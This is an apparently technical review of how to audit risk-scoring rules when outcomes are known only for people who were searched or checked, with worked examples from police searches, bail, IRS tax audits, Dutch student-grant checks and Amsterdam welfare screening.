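Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some applications didn't become loans because the applicant turned down the bank's terms, perhaps for a better offer from a competitor. Lenders try to select safe cases, whereas police try to select risky ones, so the researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. They then varied how many times as high the unfunded applicants' default rate could be.

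They evaluated a credit score trained only on funded applications by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The error would be 0.143 if outcomes were missing at random, but could be between 0.138 and 0.182 if unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default.

The score seemed less accurate for poorer applicants. Assuming outcomes were missing at random, its error was 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The two groups' error ranges did not overlap until the researchers allowed unfunded applicants to be 1.69 times as likely to default. Dismissing the disparity therefore requires arguing that hidden selection could be at least that strong. Even then, the disparity might be real, because overlapping ranges show only that the errors could be equal.

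Measured by AUC, there was hardly any disparity to begin with. The AUC was 0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it. If unfunded applicants were up to 1.25 times as likely to default, the AUC would range from 0.581 to 0.654 below the median and from 0.567 to 0.653 above it, and these ranges almost coincide.

The squared errors look large for such a rare outcome. Predicting 2% for every funded applicant would give an average squared error of about 0.02, so either the score greatly overstated the risk of default or the evaluation data contained far more defaults than the bank's loans did. The application is better evidence of how the method works than of how accurate a lender's scores are.

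Assumptions about hidden selection can also change who gets a loan. The researchers built a second score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded the one-third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary score to the second score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

An auditor of the first city could use the same technique on precision. The city's actual rule flags type B in the disfavoured group and all white people. If outcomes were missing at random, 52.5% of flagged white people and 45% of flagged members of the disfavoured group would have contraband. If the auditor instead allows unsearched people's risk to be as low as some fraction of searched people's, each percentage becomes a range, and the two ranges overlap once that fraction falls to about 0.79. The real fractions are between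 0.38 and 0.55, and the real percentages are in the opposite order, at 35% for white people and 40% for the disfavoured group. An auditor who thinks officers are even moderately good at spotting contraband should not rely on the 7.5-point gap.

### Assuming nothing about the people nobody searched

Without assumptions, the range for a type's risk is as wide as the share of its members that officers didn't search. In New York, officers searched about one in eleven of the people they stopped, so the average range would cover about 91 percentage points. Ranges this wide are nearly useless for estimating risk, but they can sometimes settle a comparison between two rules.

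*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this approach to "less discriminatory alternatives", a term from US discrimination law. A rule counts as one if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the audited rule, and better in at least one of these respects. Accuracy is the fraction of people the rule classifies correctly, and a rule is fairer if the shares of the two groups it flags are closer together, so only accuracy depends on the missing outcomes.

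The paper fills in every missing outcome in the current rule's favor. People the rule flags but officers never searched count as carriers, and everyone else without an outcome counts as innocent. If an alternative rule still makes fewer errors for both groups, it does so whatever the missing outcomes really were.

Suppose a rule flags a type that has 100 members in each group. In each group, officers searched 60 of the 100 and found nothing on 55. An alternative rule that doesn't flag the type corrects those 55 errors in each group. It misses the five people caught with contraband and, if all 40 unsearched people also had contraband, misses 45 in total. Even in that worst case, the alternative is more accurate for both groups because it corrects more errors than it adds.

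The paper proves that if the current rule fails this check, a single alternative rule improves accuracy for both groups under every possible pattern of missing outcomes, without widening the gap between the shares of each group that are flagged. The alternative doesn't need group membership as an input. The method also yields the largest improvement that can be guaranteed to both groups.

However, a rule trained on ordinary police records would rarely fail such an audit. As the example suggests, an alternative rule is certain to be more accurate for a group only if known outcomes show that the current rule is wrong about more than half of the group's members whom the two rules treat differently. Officers must therefore have searched more than half of those people. Officers make one search for every eleven stops, so this can happen only among types of people they search far more often than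 average.

The accuracy measure is also restrictive because it weights a needless search and a missed carrier equally. An agency that flags people at a 20% risk evidently considers a missed carrier four times as bad as a needless search. If outcomes are missing at random, the paper's method works with any measure of error and includes a statistical test that allows for chance. In the October 2026 draft, the equivalent test for unrestricted selection, the software and the applications to real data are still in progress.

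### Questions the bounds can settle

In the first city, with c_min at 0.42, the answers to an auditor's questions depend on the assumption.

| Question | Nothing assumed | Unsearched people no riskier than searched |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule flag a smaller share of the disfavoured group? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it right not to flag type A in the disfavoured group? | Undecided | Yes |
| Was it right to flag white people of type A? | Undecided | Undecided |
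| Does the model underestimate the risk of any type? | Undecided | No |
| Which group carries contraband more often? | Undecided | Undecided |
| Is precision higher for the disfavoured group? | Undecided | Undecided |
| Would flagging only type B be a less discriminatory alternative? | Undecided | Yes |
| Did officers' bias lower the disfavoured group's flagged share? | Undecided | Undecided |

The most useful answer concerns the alternative rule, which flags only type B. It would change nothing for the disfavoured group, but it would stop flagging white people of type A. Their risk is at most 0.50 under the assumption, so not flagging them produces no more errors than flagging them, and it closes the 50-point gap in flagged shares. The auditor can conclude this without knowing where their risk lies between 0.10 and 0.50, but only if both kinds of error count equally. An agency that wants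 to search everyone with a risk of at least 0.42 could object that this group's true risk might be 0.45.

The assumption also confirms every decision not to flag a type, because it implies that the model's predictions are never too low. To confirm a flag, the lower limit has to reach c_min, so officers' finds alone must equal at least that share of everyone in the type. With c_min at 0.20, this would confirm the flags on every type except white people of type A. Confirming a flag is much harder at real search rates. In the Nashville traffic stops, officers searched about 4% of drivers and found contraband in roughly a fifth of the searches. For a type with those rates, the true risk could be anywhere from just under 1% to about 21%.

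The ranges do not show whether officers are biased, because the second city has the same ranges and its officers have no bias. The true risk for its white people of type A is 0.26, which also lies between 0.10 and 0.50. More searches by the same officers would give more precise estimates of the ends of each range but would not bring those ends closer together.

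## Audits that use differences between decision-makers

Comparing officers who search at different rates can narrow the range of possible risks for the people who were not searched. If chance decides which officer a person meets, some of the people one officer lets go are similar to people searched by an officer who searches more often. The second officer's records show what the searched people were carrying.

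### Extending a line to everyone

Suppose the first city's officers differ in how readily they search white people. Some search 20% of the white people of type A they meet, some 40% and some 60%, and chance assigns similar people to each officer. The officers who search 20% search only the people with a risk of 0.5, so their hit rate is 0.50. Those who search 40% add the people with a risk of 0.4, which lowers the hit rate to 0.45. Those who search 60% also add the people with a risk of 0.3, and their hit rate is 0.40. An auditor who extends this straight line to a search rate of 100% gets a hit rate of 0.30. That is type A's true risk, because an officer who searched everybody wouldn't be selecting whom to search.

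In the second city, 100 white people of type A have a risk of 0.5 and the other 400 have a risk of 0.2, so the hit rate falls faster.

| Share of white type A searched | First city, hit rate | First city, finds per person stopped | Second city, hit rate | Second city, finds per person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 45% | 18% | 35% | 14% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 30% | 18% |
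| 100%, by a straight line | 30% | 38% | 8% | 26% |
| 100%, truth | 30% | 30% | 26% | 26% |

The cities had identical records when all their officers behaved like those in the first row. The busier officers reveal the difference. Going from 20% to 40% means 100 more searches, which produce 40 more finds in the first city and 20 in the second. So the least active officers in the first city are passing over white people with a 40% risk. If they search members of the disfavoured group whose risk is only 25%, they are biased. In the second city, the white people they pass over have a 20% risk, and the same behaviour is consistent with one threshold for everybody. (This comparison assumes that busier officers search everyone the others would have searched, and then some more.)

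The table also shows how the extrapolation can go wrong. Hit rates follow a straight line in the first city, while finds per person follow one in the second. An auditor who extends the wrong measure in a straight line gets 38% instead of 30%, or 8% instead of 26%. Three exact points are enough to show which measure is straight, but chance errors in real records can hide the curve in the other. It helps if some officers search nearly everyone, because then there is little left to extrapolate.

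The method fails if officers who search more people also meet different people, for example because they work in higher-crime precincts. It also fails if officers affect the records in any way other than by choosing whom to search. For example, officers who search more people may search hastily and miss contraband, and the line would then end too low.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out what random assignment can establish without extrapolation. A simple formula for a type's risk divides the difference in finds between officers by the difference in searches. For the first city it gives (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.35. This is the average risk of the people whom only the busier officers search, and it equals the type's true risk only if those people are typical of their type. Chen and colleagues prove that this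 kind of condition is necessary and sufficient for the formula to be correct. The condition holds, for instance, if the records contain everything that predicts the outcome, or if a busier officer raises everyone's chance of a search by the same amount. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings, and officers who search in order of risk violate it.

Without that condition, random assignment still narrows the bounds on the true risk, which must fit every officer's records. If nothing else is assumed, the records of officers who search 20% put the risk between 0.10 and 0.90, and adding the records of those who search 60% narrows the range to between 0.24 and 0.64. In an experiment on 10,459 loan records with ten simulated loan officers, Chen and colleagues found that a classifier built on such ranges did better than one built on the formula, even when the formula's condition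 held. They suspect this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

### Contraction

An older method, contraction, avoids extrapolation by using only people whose outcomes are known. Chen and colleagues trace it to *The Selective Labels Problem* and a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and others. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, then removes those an algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how the remaining defendants behaved with how the defendants released by the stricter judge behaved. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges see similar cases. By this method, algorithms outperformed some of the judges.

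For searches, the audit starts with the officers who search most. Suppose some officers in the first city search white people at a threshold of 0.25, while more selective officers use 0.45. Out of every 1,000 similar people, the busier officers search 700 and the selective officers search 300. To match the selective officers' 300 searches, a rule that ranks type B above type A keeps 300 of the 400 type B people whom the busier officers searched. The selective officers do better than the rule, finding contraband on 53% of the people they search, compared with 45% for the rule.

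Even the 45% overstates how well the rule would do on its own. The busy officers had already left out the least suspicious members of type B, using information the rule doesn't have. If the rule chose 300 people from all of type B, it would find contraband on 40%. Contraction therefore evaluates a rule combined with the busiest officers' judgement, and it can't evaluate searches of people those officers let go. This is a serious limitation when the question is whether a rule flags too many or too few members of a group.

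### Bail judges in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, did extrapolate. They used 567,687 New York City bail cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 265 judges. S = 1 means the judge released the defendant, and Y = 1 means the defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested if released. Arnold and colleagues call Y the defendant's misconduct potential. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed a court date or were rearrested.

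Supervising judges draw up rotating schedules, so within one courtroom, shift, day of the week and month, defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance. Defendants' recorded features were about the same for lenient and strict judges, as random assignment implies. No judge released everyone, but some released 85% or more, so estimating outcomes at a 100% release rate takes much less extrapolation than in the search example.

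The conventional risk score in the study is a linear regression on 12 features, such as age, current charge and past convictions, fitted to released defendants. It doesn't use race. Arnold and colleagues define discrimination as a difference in scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. It is the coefficient Δ in

score = α + ΔR + φY + ε,

where R = 1 for Black defendants. For a linear score, Δ splits into one part for each feature:

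Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ.

Γₖ is the racial gap in feature k among defendants with the same misconduct potential, and βₖ is the weight the score gives that feature. Suppose, hypothetically, that a past felony conviction is 8 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of biased policing or prosecution. If a conviction adds 0.10 to the score, this feature adds 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, to Δ.

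To remove the discrimination, they subtract Γₖ from feature k for every Black defendant and then refit the score. In the example, a Black defendant with a felony conviction would get 0.92 for that feature instead of 1. No feature then has a racial gap among people with the same misconduct potential, so no linear score built from the features can have one either.

To calculate Γₖ, the auditor needs averages involving Y across all defendants, including those detained, but not each defendant's Y. These averages are the overall misconduct rate, the share of defendants who are Black and would commit misconduct, and a similar figure for each feature. With 12 features, there are 14 averages. Arnold and colleagues calculated each average among the defendants each judge released, plotted the results against the judges' release rates, and extended the curve to 100%. Judges don't have to agree on who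 is risky, because a 100% release rate includes every defendant, however a judge ranks them.

| Score | Gap for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential | Mean squared error, compared with the conventional score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 percentage points (8%) | – |
| Corrected for selection only | 2.7 points | about 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for selection, with racial gaps removed from the features | 0 | 12.1% lower |

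Correcting for selection produces the whole gain in accuracy and barely changes the racial gap. Adjusting the features closes the gap and reduces accuracy only slightly. The zero in the last row follows from the method and isn't an empirical finding. The accuracy figures come from the same extrapolated averages, so nobody has checked them against the behaviour of detained defendants.

The conventional score's gap hardly depends on how the curve is extended: it is 2.4 points with a straight line and 2.7 with a quadratic. The gap after correcting for selection alone varies more, from 2.1 points with a straight line to 4.2 with a quadratic. Part of the conventional gap may also come from the outcome the score predicts, since rearrests depend on the police. When the score predicts only missed court dates, the gap is 1.1 points.

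Data on released defendants alone would have been enough to remove most of the gap. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted the features without correcting for selection, only 0.2 to 0.4 points remained. That is reassuring for bail, where the records contain outcomes for 72% of people, but it doesn't show that the same adjustment would work for searches, where the records usually contain outcomes for fewer than one in ten.

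Infra-marginality affects Δ just as it affects error rates, so an accurate score can count as discriminatory under Δ if one group really has more high-risk members. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a score that is fair by their definition will generally be unfair by some other definition.

It is also unclear whether either score is legal in the US. A conventional score may violate rules against disparate impact, because its average differs by race among people with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted score avoids this difference by subtracting a number from Black defendants' features, but this explicit use of race may count as disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues leave policymakers to resolve the conflict.

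### Why searches are harder

Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, provide the closest equivalent for police searches. They studied about 5 million speeding stops by Texas highway troopers from 2009 to 2015. Which trooper stops a speeding driver is roughly random on a given stretch of road at a given time of the week.

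But troopers searched only about 1% of these drivers. A trooper at the 90th percentile searched 3%, and one at the 10th percentile searched none. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so the hit rate stayed about the same, at 31% overall. If it stayed there even when troopers searched everyone, nearly a third of all speeding drivers would be carrying contraband, which is hard to believe. The hit rate presumably falls somewhere between search rates of 3% and 100%, where there are no data. Without extrapolation, the records of a trooper who searches 3% of drivers are consistent with any contraband rate from about 1% to 98%.

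Some drivers may have almost no chance of being searched by anyone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that we should expect such cases when the people who create the labels are trying to predict the outcome. It proposes learning from the experts' decisions where they are very confident, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. For searches, this would mean counting people as innocent if no officer ever searches them, which applies label Y·S to part of the population. If all the officers make the same mistake about one group, the model will learn it.

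Officers also choose whom to stop, whereas judges don't choose their defendants. Feigenberg and Miller used speeding stops because troopers have less discretion over them than over stops for minor violations that serve as a pretext. Their results held when they compared different stops of the same driver and troopers on either side of a patrol-area border. This makes their comparison credible for speeding drivers on highways, but pedestrian stops like New York's involve far more discretion. The problem remains even in traffic stops. *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2025) found that the same motorists were more likely to be searched, and probably more likely to be stopped, when they drove a low-status vehicle.

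Customs looks more promising because official rules may require random assignment of inspectors, but those rules are not always followed. At Madagascar's main port, inspectors handled 10% of taxable import declarations in breach of the rules, according to a World Bank summary of research there. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) found in *Corruption in Customs* that these declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. An auditor who assumed random assignment would conclude that some inspectors were just lenient, and would take a corrupt inspector's clean reports as evidence of low risk. When a third party took over the assignments, a new form of manipulation appeared.

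No published audit seems to use the New York extrapolation to judge a search or inspection rule. Chen and colleagues mention that contraction has been applied to immigration detention, using differences in release rates between prisons. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a model on Italian tax audits that officials had chosen. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the model's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 39%. This estimate concerns revenue and doesn't show how officials' bias affects the model.

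### A direct test of bias reversal

An audit can also use differences between officers without extrapolation, by training the same model separately on searches by more biased and less biased officers and comparing the share of the group that each version flags. Nobody seems to have done this, so the design below is an inference from Rambachan and Roth's model.

The auditor picks officers who work in the same places at the same times and search white people at about the same rate, then divides them by how often they search the disfavoured group. If the officers meet similar people and are equally good at judging them, those who search the disfavoured group more have a higher τ. The auditor trains one model on each half's records and applies both to the same people. In the two-type example, with τ at 0 for one half and 0.2 for the other, the results would be:

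| | Label Y, c_min = 0.42 | Label Y·S, c_min = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured group flagged, less biased officers' records | 100% | 50% |
| Disfavoured group flagged, more biased officers' records | 50% | 100% |
| White people flagged, either half's records | 100% | 50% |

The flagged share doesn't depend on missing outcomes, so the test works even if no officer searches more than a few percent of people. An auditor can also check whether the two models flag the same share of white people. If they don't, the halves probably differ in something besides τ, such as skill or thoroughness.

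An officer with few stops can look biased by chance, so the auditor should rank officers using one part of their stops and train the models on another. More biased officers also make more searches, which gives their model more data, so the auditor should train both models on equal numbers of searches.

The Texas results come close to this test for a model that uses only race, place and time. When such a model is trained on searched drivers, its predictions for a group depend on how low officers set their search threshold for that group, whether because searches take them little effort or because they are biased. So if more searching lowers predictions, troopers who search black drivers more should have lower hit rates for black drivers. Feigenberg and Miller found that, within each racial group, hit rates were roughly constant across troopers with different search rates. More biased searching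 would therefore have little effect on the share of a group that a model like this flags under label Y.

Bias would matter a great deal under label Y·S, which counts unsearched drivers as innocent. Troopers found contraband in 33.0% of searches of black drivers and 36.5% of searches of white drivers, so a model trained only on searches, with race as its only input, would score black drivers slightly lower. But troopers searched 2.2% of black drivers and 0.8% of white drivers. Under Y·S, the recorded contraband rates are therefore 0.73% for black drivers and 0.28% for white drivers, and the model would score black drivers more than twice as high as white drivers.

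Constant hit rates are consistent with Theorem 1, which allows predictions to stay the same. They suggest that troopers can't tell which of the drivers they consider searching are more likely to have contraband. If so, the unrecorded information that causes bias reversal has little effect. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reaches a related conclusion from a model of résumé screening. In that model, an algorithm can remove past bias only if the human decisions in its training data were noisy enough, because noisy decisions act like small experiments.

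Another explanation is that better troopers search more, which could hide a falling hit rate. Feigenberg and Miller checked this by looking at how each trooper's finds changed as that trooper's search rate varied between locations. This relationship was statistically indistinguishable from the one they found when comparing different troopers. They also found that the hit rate changed little when Texas sent many more troopers to the border region in 2014 and searches there rose sharply. They cite a similar result by MacDonald and Fagan for New York, where a police policy increased searches and frisks in certain places, especially of black and Hispanic people, without affecting hit rates.

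This is the best field evidence on how strong bias reversal is likely to be, and it suggests the effect is weak. Real troopers seem to be much less precise than the officers in Rambachan and Roth's simulation. Still, the average could stay constant while predictions fall for some types of driver and rise for others, and the share of drivers a rule flags depends on the prediction for each type. The Texas records identify the trooper and can be linked to drivers' stop and arrest histories, so researchers could use them to run the full test.

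## Random checks and what they found in deployed screening systems

Comparing officers can reveal something about people whom some officers would search and others would let go, but not about people whom no officer would search. An agency can learn about people in the second group by checking some people at random, regardless of their score or how suspicious they look.

### Why a lottery removes the selection problem

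A lottery ignores the unrecorded information that officers use to choose whom to search. The people it draws therefore resemble everyone else, apart from chance, even in ways the data don't record:

E[Y | X, R, drawn at random] = E[Y | X, R].

The missing-at-random assumption, which an auditor normally has to take on trust, is then true by design.

Suppose the first city searches one in five people of each type by lottery, or 100 people of type A and 100 of type B in each group. In each group, it would find contraband on about 30 of the type A people and 40 of the type B people. If a rule flags only type B, its precision in this sample is 40 out of 100, its true positive rate is 40 out of 70 and its false positive rate is 60 out of 130. Those are the true figures for both groups. Precision calculated from the officers' own searches was 45% for the disfavoured group and 55% for white people.

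An agency can draw flagged people in the lottery more often than others, as long as everyone has some chance of being drawn and the agency records each person's chance. An auditor then counts a drawn person who had a 1% chance as 100 people, and one who had a 10% chance as ten. Reweighting officers' searches works the same way, but the auditor has to estimate each person's chance from recorded features because the agency didn't set it.

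The agency must then check everyone it draws. If some of them can't be found or don't respond, part of the selection problem returns. Checkers who know the scores may also look harder at people with high ones.

Although the first and second cities have identical records, random checks would find contraband on about 35% of white people in the first and 30% in the second. But an auditor couldn't tell from these checks which city has biased officers. In the first city, the white people whom officers pass over have an average risk of 0.25 in type A and 0.30 in type B, while the disfavoured people whom officers search average 0.40 and 0.45. Unbiased officers with a threshold of 0.35 could have produced the same averages if individual risks were close to those averages. To estimate τ, the agency could ask officers to write down how suspicious they find each person before the random check. An auditor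 could then look at the least suspicious people whom officers would have searched and compare how often those in each group had contraband.

### How many checks it takes

To compare violation rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups, an auditor needs roughly this many random checks in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With this number, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For rates of 2% and 3%, the term in square brackets is 0.0487 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 3,800.

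| What the auditor wants to tell apart | Random checks per group |
|---|---|
| Violation rates of 20% and 30% | 290 |
| Violation rates of 3% and 6% | 750 |
| Violation rates of 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| True positive rates of 60% and 70%, if 2% of each group are violators | 17,700 |

The last number is large because the true positive rate depends only on violators, and 3,800 checks at a 2% violation rate find only about 76 violators. Measuring precision takes fewer checks because the auditor only has to check a random sample of flagged people. For example, the first city's actual rule, which flags all white people but only type B in the disfavoured group, has a precision of 35% for white people and 40% for the disfavoured group. Telling these figures apart takes about 1,500 checks per group.

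Most of these checks fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and a check can be a serious burden. US tax authorities usually freeze a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit. In Amsterdam, welfare investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes.

### Where agencies may check at random

Tax and benefit agencies have the most freedom to run random checks, and sometimes they must. US federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which in effect obliges the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit a minimum number of randomly chosen returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

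Random checks are also a normal part of customs work. The EU's Union Customs Code requires customs controls other than random checks to be based mainly on risk analysis. Officers at the US border can carry out routine searches without suspicion, and US appeals courts have allowed airport screening without suspicion of the individual traveller.

A US police department can't audit a contraband rule by searching a random sample of pedestrians or drivers. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, but random selection doesn't provide grounds for suspicion. *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) barred police from stopping individual drivers at random to check their licences, and *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) barred roadblocks whose main purpose is to find drugs.

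An agency could use a lottery to choose whom to search from among the people it may lawfully search. That would remove officers' discretion within this group, but it would produce no outcomes for people who gave officers no grounds for suspicion, so a rule that flags such people would remain untested on them.

### Tax audits in the United States

The best evidence from random checks comes from the IRS. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. They also had 71,878 audits for tax years 2010 to 2014 from the IRS's National Research Program, which draws a stratified random sample of returns each year and examines them almost line by line.

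The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They used two estimators, one that should understate the racial gap in audit rates and one that should overstate it. North Carolina voter records, which include race, supported these expectations for the whole population and for people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Among EITC claimants, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

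Most of this disparity comes from automated selection. About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns were chosen by a program that flags returns using rules and risk scores, with no manual review at the selection stage. The program uses neither race nor address as an input.

The random audits let the researchers test why the gap arises. They treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a small population in which they knew everyone's outcome, then simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate. Some simulations ranked returns by what the auditors found, as if the IRS could know this in advance. Others used a model's predictions.

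| How the IRS chooses EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

(These figures use the lower estimate of the racial gap.)

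Here too, which group the IRS audits more depends on which label the model predicts. Public documents describe the main EITC program as a search for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, and they lead to large credit adjustments. But the largest amounts of unreported tax mostly come from business income, and the people who hide the most of it are disproportionately not Black.

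Even with perfect knowledge of who overclaimed credits, a search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points between the audit rates of Black and other taxpayers. The actual gap is about 2.0 points, and prediction errors may explain some of the difference. In the researchers' credit model, Black taxpayers had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, and both differences lead to more audits of Black taxpayers. The IRS's own measure for predicting wrongly claimed children had the same pattern.

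One possible reason is missing data. Birth certificates had no information about the father for 53.6% of children claimed by Black EITC claimants, compared with 36.9% for other claimants, which makes it harder to confirm from the records that a Black father is entitled to claim his child. When the researchers removed six features strongly correlated with race, their credit model found about as much underreporting at the actual audit rate and had a much smaller racial gap.

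Estimating these error rates from ordinary audit records would have required assumptions about unaudited taxpayers. Even in random audits, auditors may miss some underreporting, which would distort the results if they missed more of it in one group. The estimates of race are also imperfect.

Selecting EITC returns for audit by predicted underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would also multiply audit costs nearly tenfold. The share of audits that go to returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and each of those audits costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra underreporting found would still exceed the extra cost.

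The study measures the size of the disparity but can't show how the flagged share changes with τ. The researchers trained their models on random audits, so officials' taste for auditing one group could not affect which outcomes the models learned from. Their credit model still produced a gap of about 1.75 points. An agency that removes the influence of past officials from its training data may still have a large disparity between groups.

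### Student grants in the Netherlands

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. The score depended on the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. Staff then chose students from the ranked lists to check, often with a home visit.

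People chose the criteria and weights in DUO's rule instead of fitting them to data, so there were no training labels through which officials' past bias could change the scores. The checks produced outcomes only for the students staff selected.

DUO also checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. These checks found misuse by 3.6% and 3.8% of students, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. The targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019.

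In 2014, the rate among the students whom staff chose to check was about eleven times the rate in the random sample, which shows how unrepresentative a searched sample can be. But the gap can't be attributed to unrecorded information alone, because the score also helped determine whom staff checked, and a model could take the score's three inputs into account.

The random samples also allowed a test of the criteria. Some distance categories were consistently related to misuse, but age was not. Type of education was related to it in the 2014 sample but not in the 2017 one. Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples didn't support using age or education in the score, though a larger sample might.

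At the time of that report, nobody had data on the students' backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands later supplied group totals, which Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used to follow students through the process. The addendum compares students who were born outside Europe, or had a parent who was, with students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Ratio of the non-European group's rate to the Dutch-origin group's, 2014 |
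|---|---|
| The score puts the student in a high-risk category | 2.0 |
| Staff select the student for a check | 6.2 |
| The student gets a home visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 |

The score had this effect without using origin, because students with a non-European background were more often in vocational education and more often lived near their parents. They were also older on average, which reduced the gap slightly.

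Staff then widened the disparity. Among students the score rated high risk, they were 5.5 times as likely to select someone with a non-European background as someone of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused this, but it didn't investigate the cause. Work instructions may partly explain it. For example, they exempted student houses from visits, and staff looked for students registered at a relative's address. An audit of the score alone would have missed most of the disparity in who was checked.

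The table also suggests that the checks found misuse more often in the non-European group. Its members were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing. Unless DUO failed to complete far more of its planned visits to this group, the group's hit rate was higher. The robust outcome test would then be inconclusive, since the group had both a higher check rate and a higher hit rate. A model trained on these checks, with origin as its only input, would have given the group a higher score. This is an inference from the published ratios, and it assumes that inspectors judged both groups' living arrangements alike, which the audit couldn't examine.

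The random samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group. If the 2014 sample resembled the population, in which 22% had a non-European background, it included about 85 such students. At the average misuse rate, about three of them would have been misusing the grant. An auditor would need about 750 students per group to detect even a difference between 3% and 6%, which means a simple random sample of roughly 3,400.

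For the same reason, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, audited the score by comparing the share of each group it flagged. They had scores for nearly 300,000 students but knew the outcome for only 3,179. They also tested a way to look for unequal treatment without data on anyone's background. A clustering program divided the 2014 students into three clusters using only the score's inputs and results. In one cluster, the score rated 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. They estimated that 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. This method can direct an auditor to a group that the agency never recorded, but it can't show whether the group's higher scores are accurate.

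The DUO figures are evidence only about the level of disparity, not the effect of human bias. The selection ratio fell from 6.2 in 2014 to 3.6 in 2019, but a change in the law had left the grant mostly to vocational students by 2019, so the two populations were very different. The score also didn't learn from the checks, so τ couldn't affect it in either year.

In 2024, the Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO had already stopped using the score. Since June 2023 it has checked only random samples, in which every student who receives the grant has the same chance of being checked, according to the education ministry's response to the investigations, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission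 has recommended that government agencies more widely give up data-driven profiling and either check people at random or check everyone.

Random checks alone find much less misuse than targeted ones. At DUO's 2014 rates, an agency that replaced 100 targeted checks with random ones would find about four cases instead of 39. It could instead keep the targeted system and audit it with a smaller random sample.

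### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city trained it on past investigations, so its labels covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of interpretation.

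Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed results that the city calculated for the journalists. The model's 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The only evidence about unflagged applications was caseworkers' judgement that no investigation was needed. Lighthouse describes no random sample of unflagged applications.

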